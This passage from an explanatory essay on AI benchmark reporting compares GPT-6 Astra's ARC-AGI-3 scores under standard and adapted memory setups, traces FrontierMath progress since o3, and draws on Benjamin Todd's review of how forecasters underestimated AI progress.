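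ARC Prize had released ARC-AGI-3 that March. It replaces the static puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The best models scored below 1% at first. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test setup, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark...* (Buntz, 2026). With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 99.9%. Willison notes that the higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

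The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted one preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model writing its notes in a compact algebraic notation of its own. Both scores are correct. The adapted setup may be closer to how OpenAI's customers use the model, while the standard one is better for comparing companies. A launch thread that quoted only one score would give readers a very different impression depending on which one it quoted. The gap remained in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one.

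Mathematics scores rose just as quickly. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that can take experts hours or days to solve. No model could then solve more than about 2% of them, but a month later OpenAI reported a score of 25% for o3. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said this was about a year ahead of his median forecast, which was 25% by the end of 2025.

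About a quarter of the problems were at the level of the hardest student competitions and only a quarter were research problems, so o3's 25% score didn't mean it could do a quarter of what research mathematicians do. OpenAI's chart also had a darker bar at about 7%, and the company did not explain how the two bars differed. By September 2026, models had reached 94%.

That figure comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had predicted only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

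Todd's findings are good evidence that excitement about o3 was closer to the truth than indifference. A reader in December 2024 who took Das's post to mean that AI was improving very fast would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who ignored it because 174 people could still beat the model.

But "superhuman" was a claim about o3's result in December 2024, and later models' results can't make it true. A company deciding in early 2025 whether o3 could replace its best programmer needed to know what o3 could do, at what cost and with how many tries. The scores of a model released in 2026 would not have helped.
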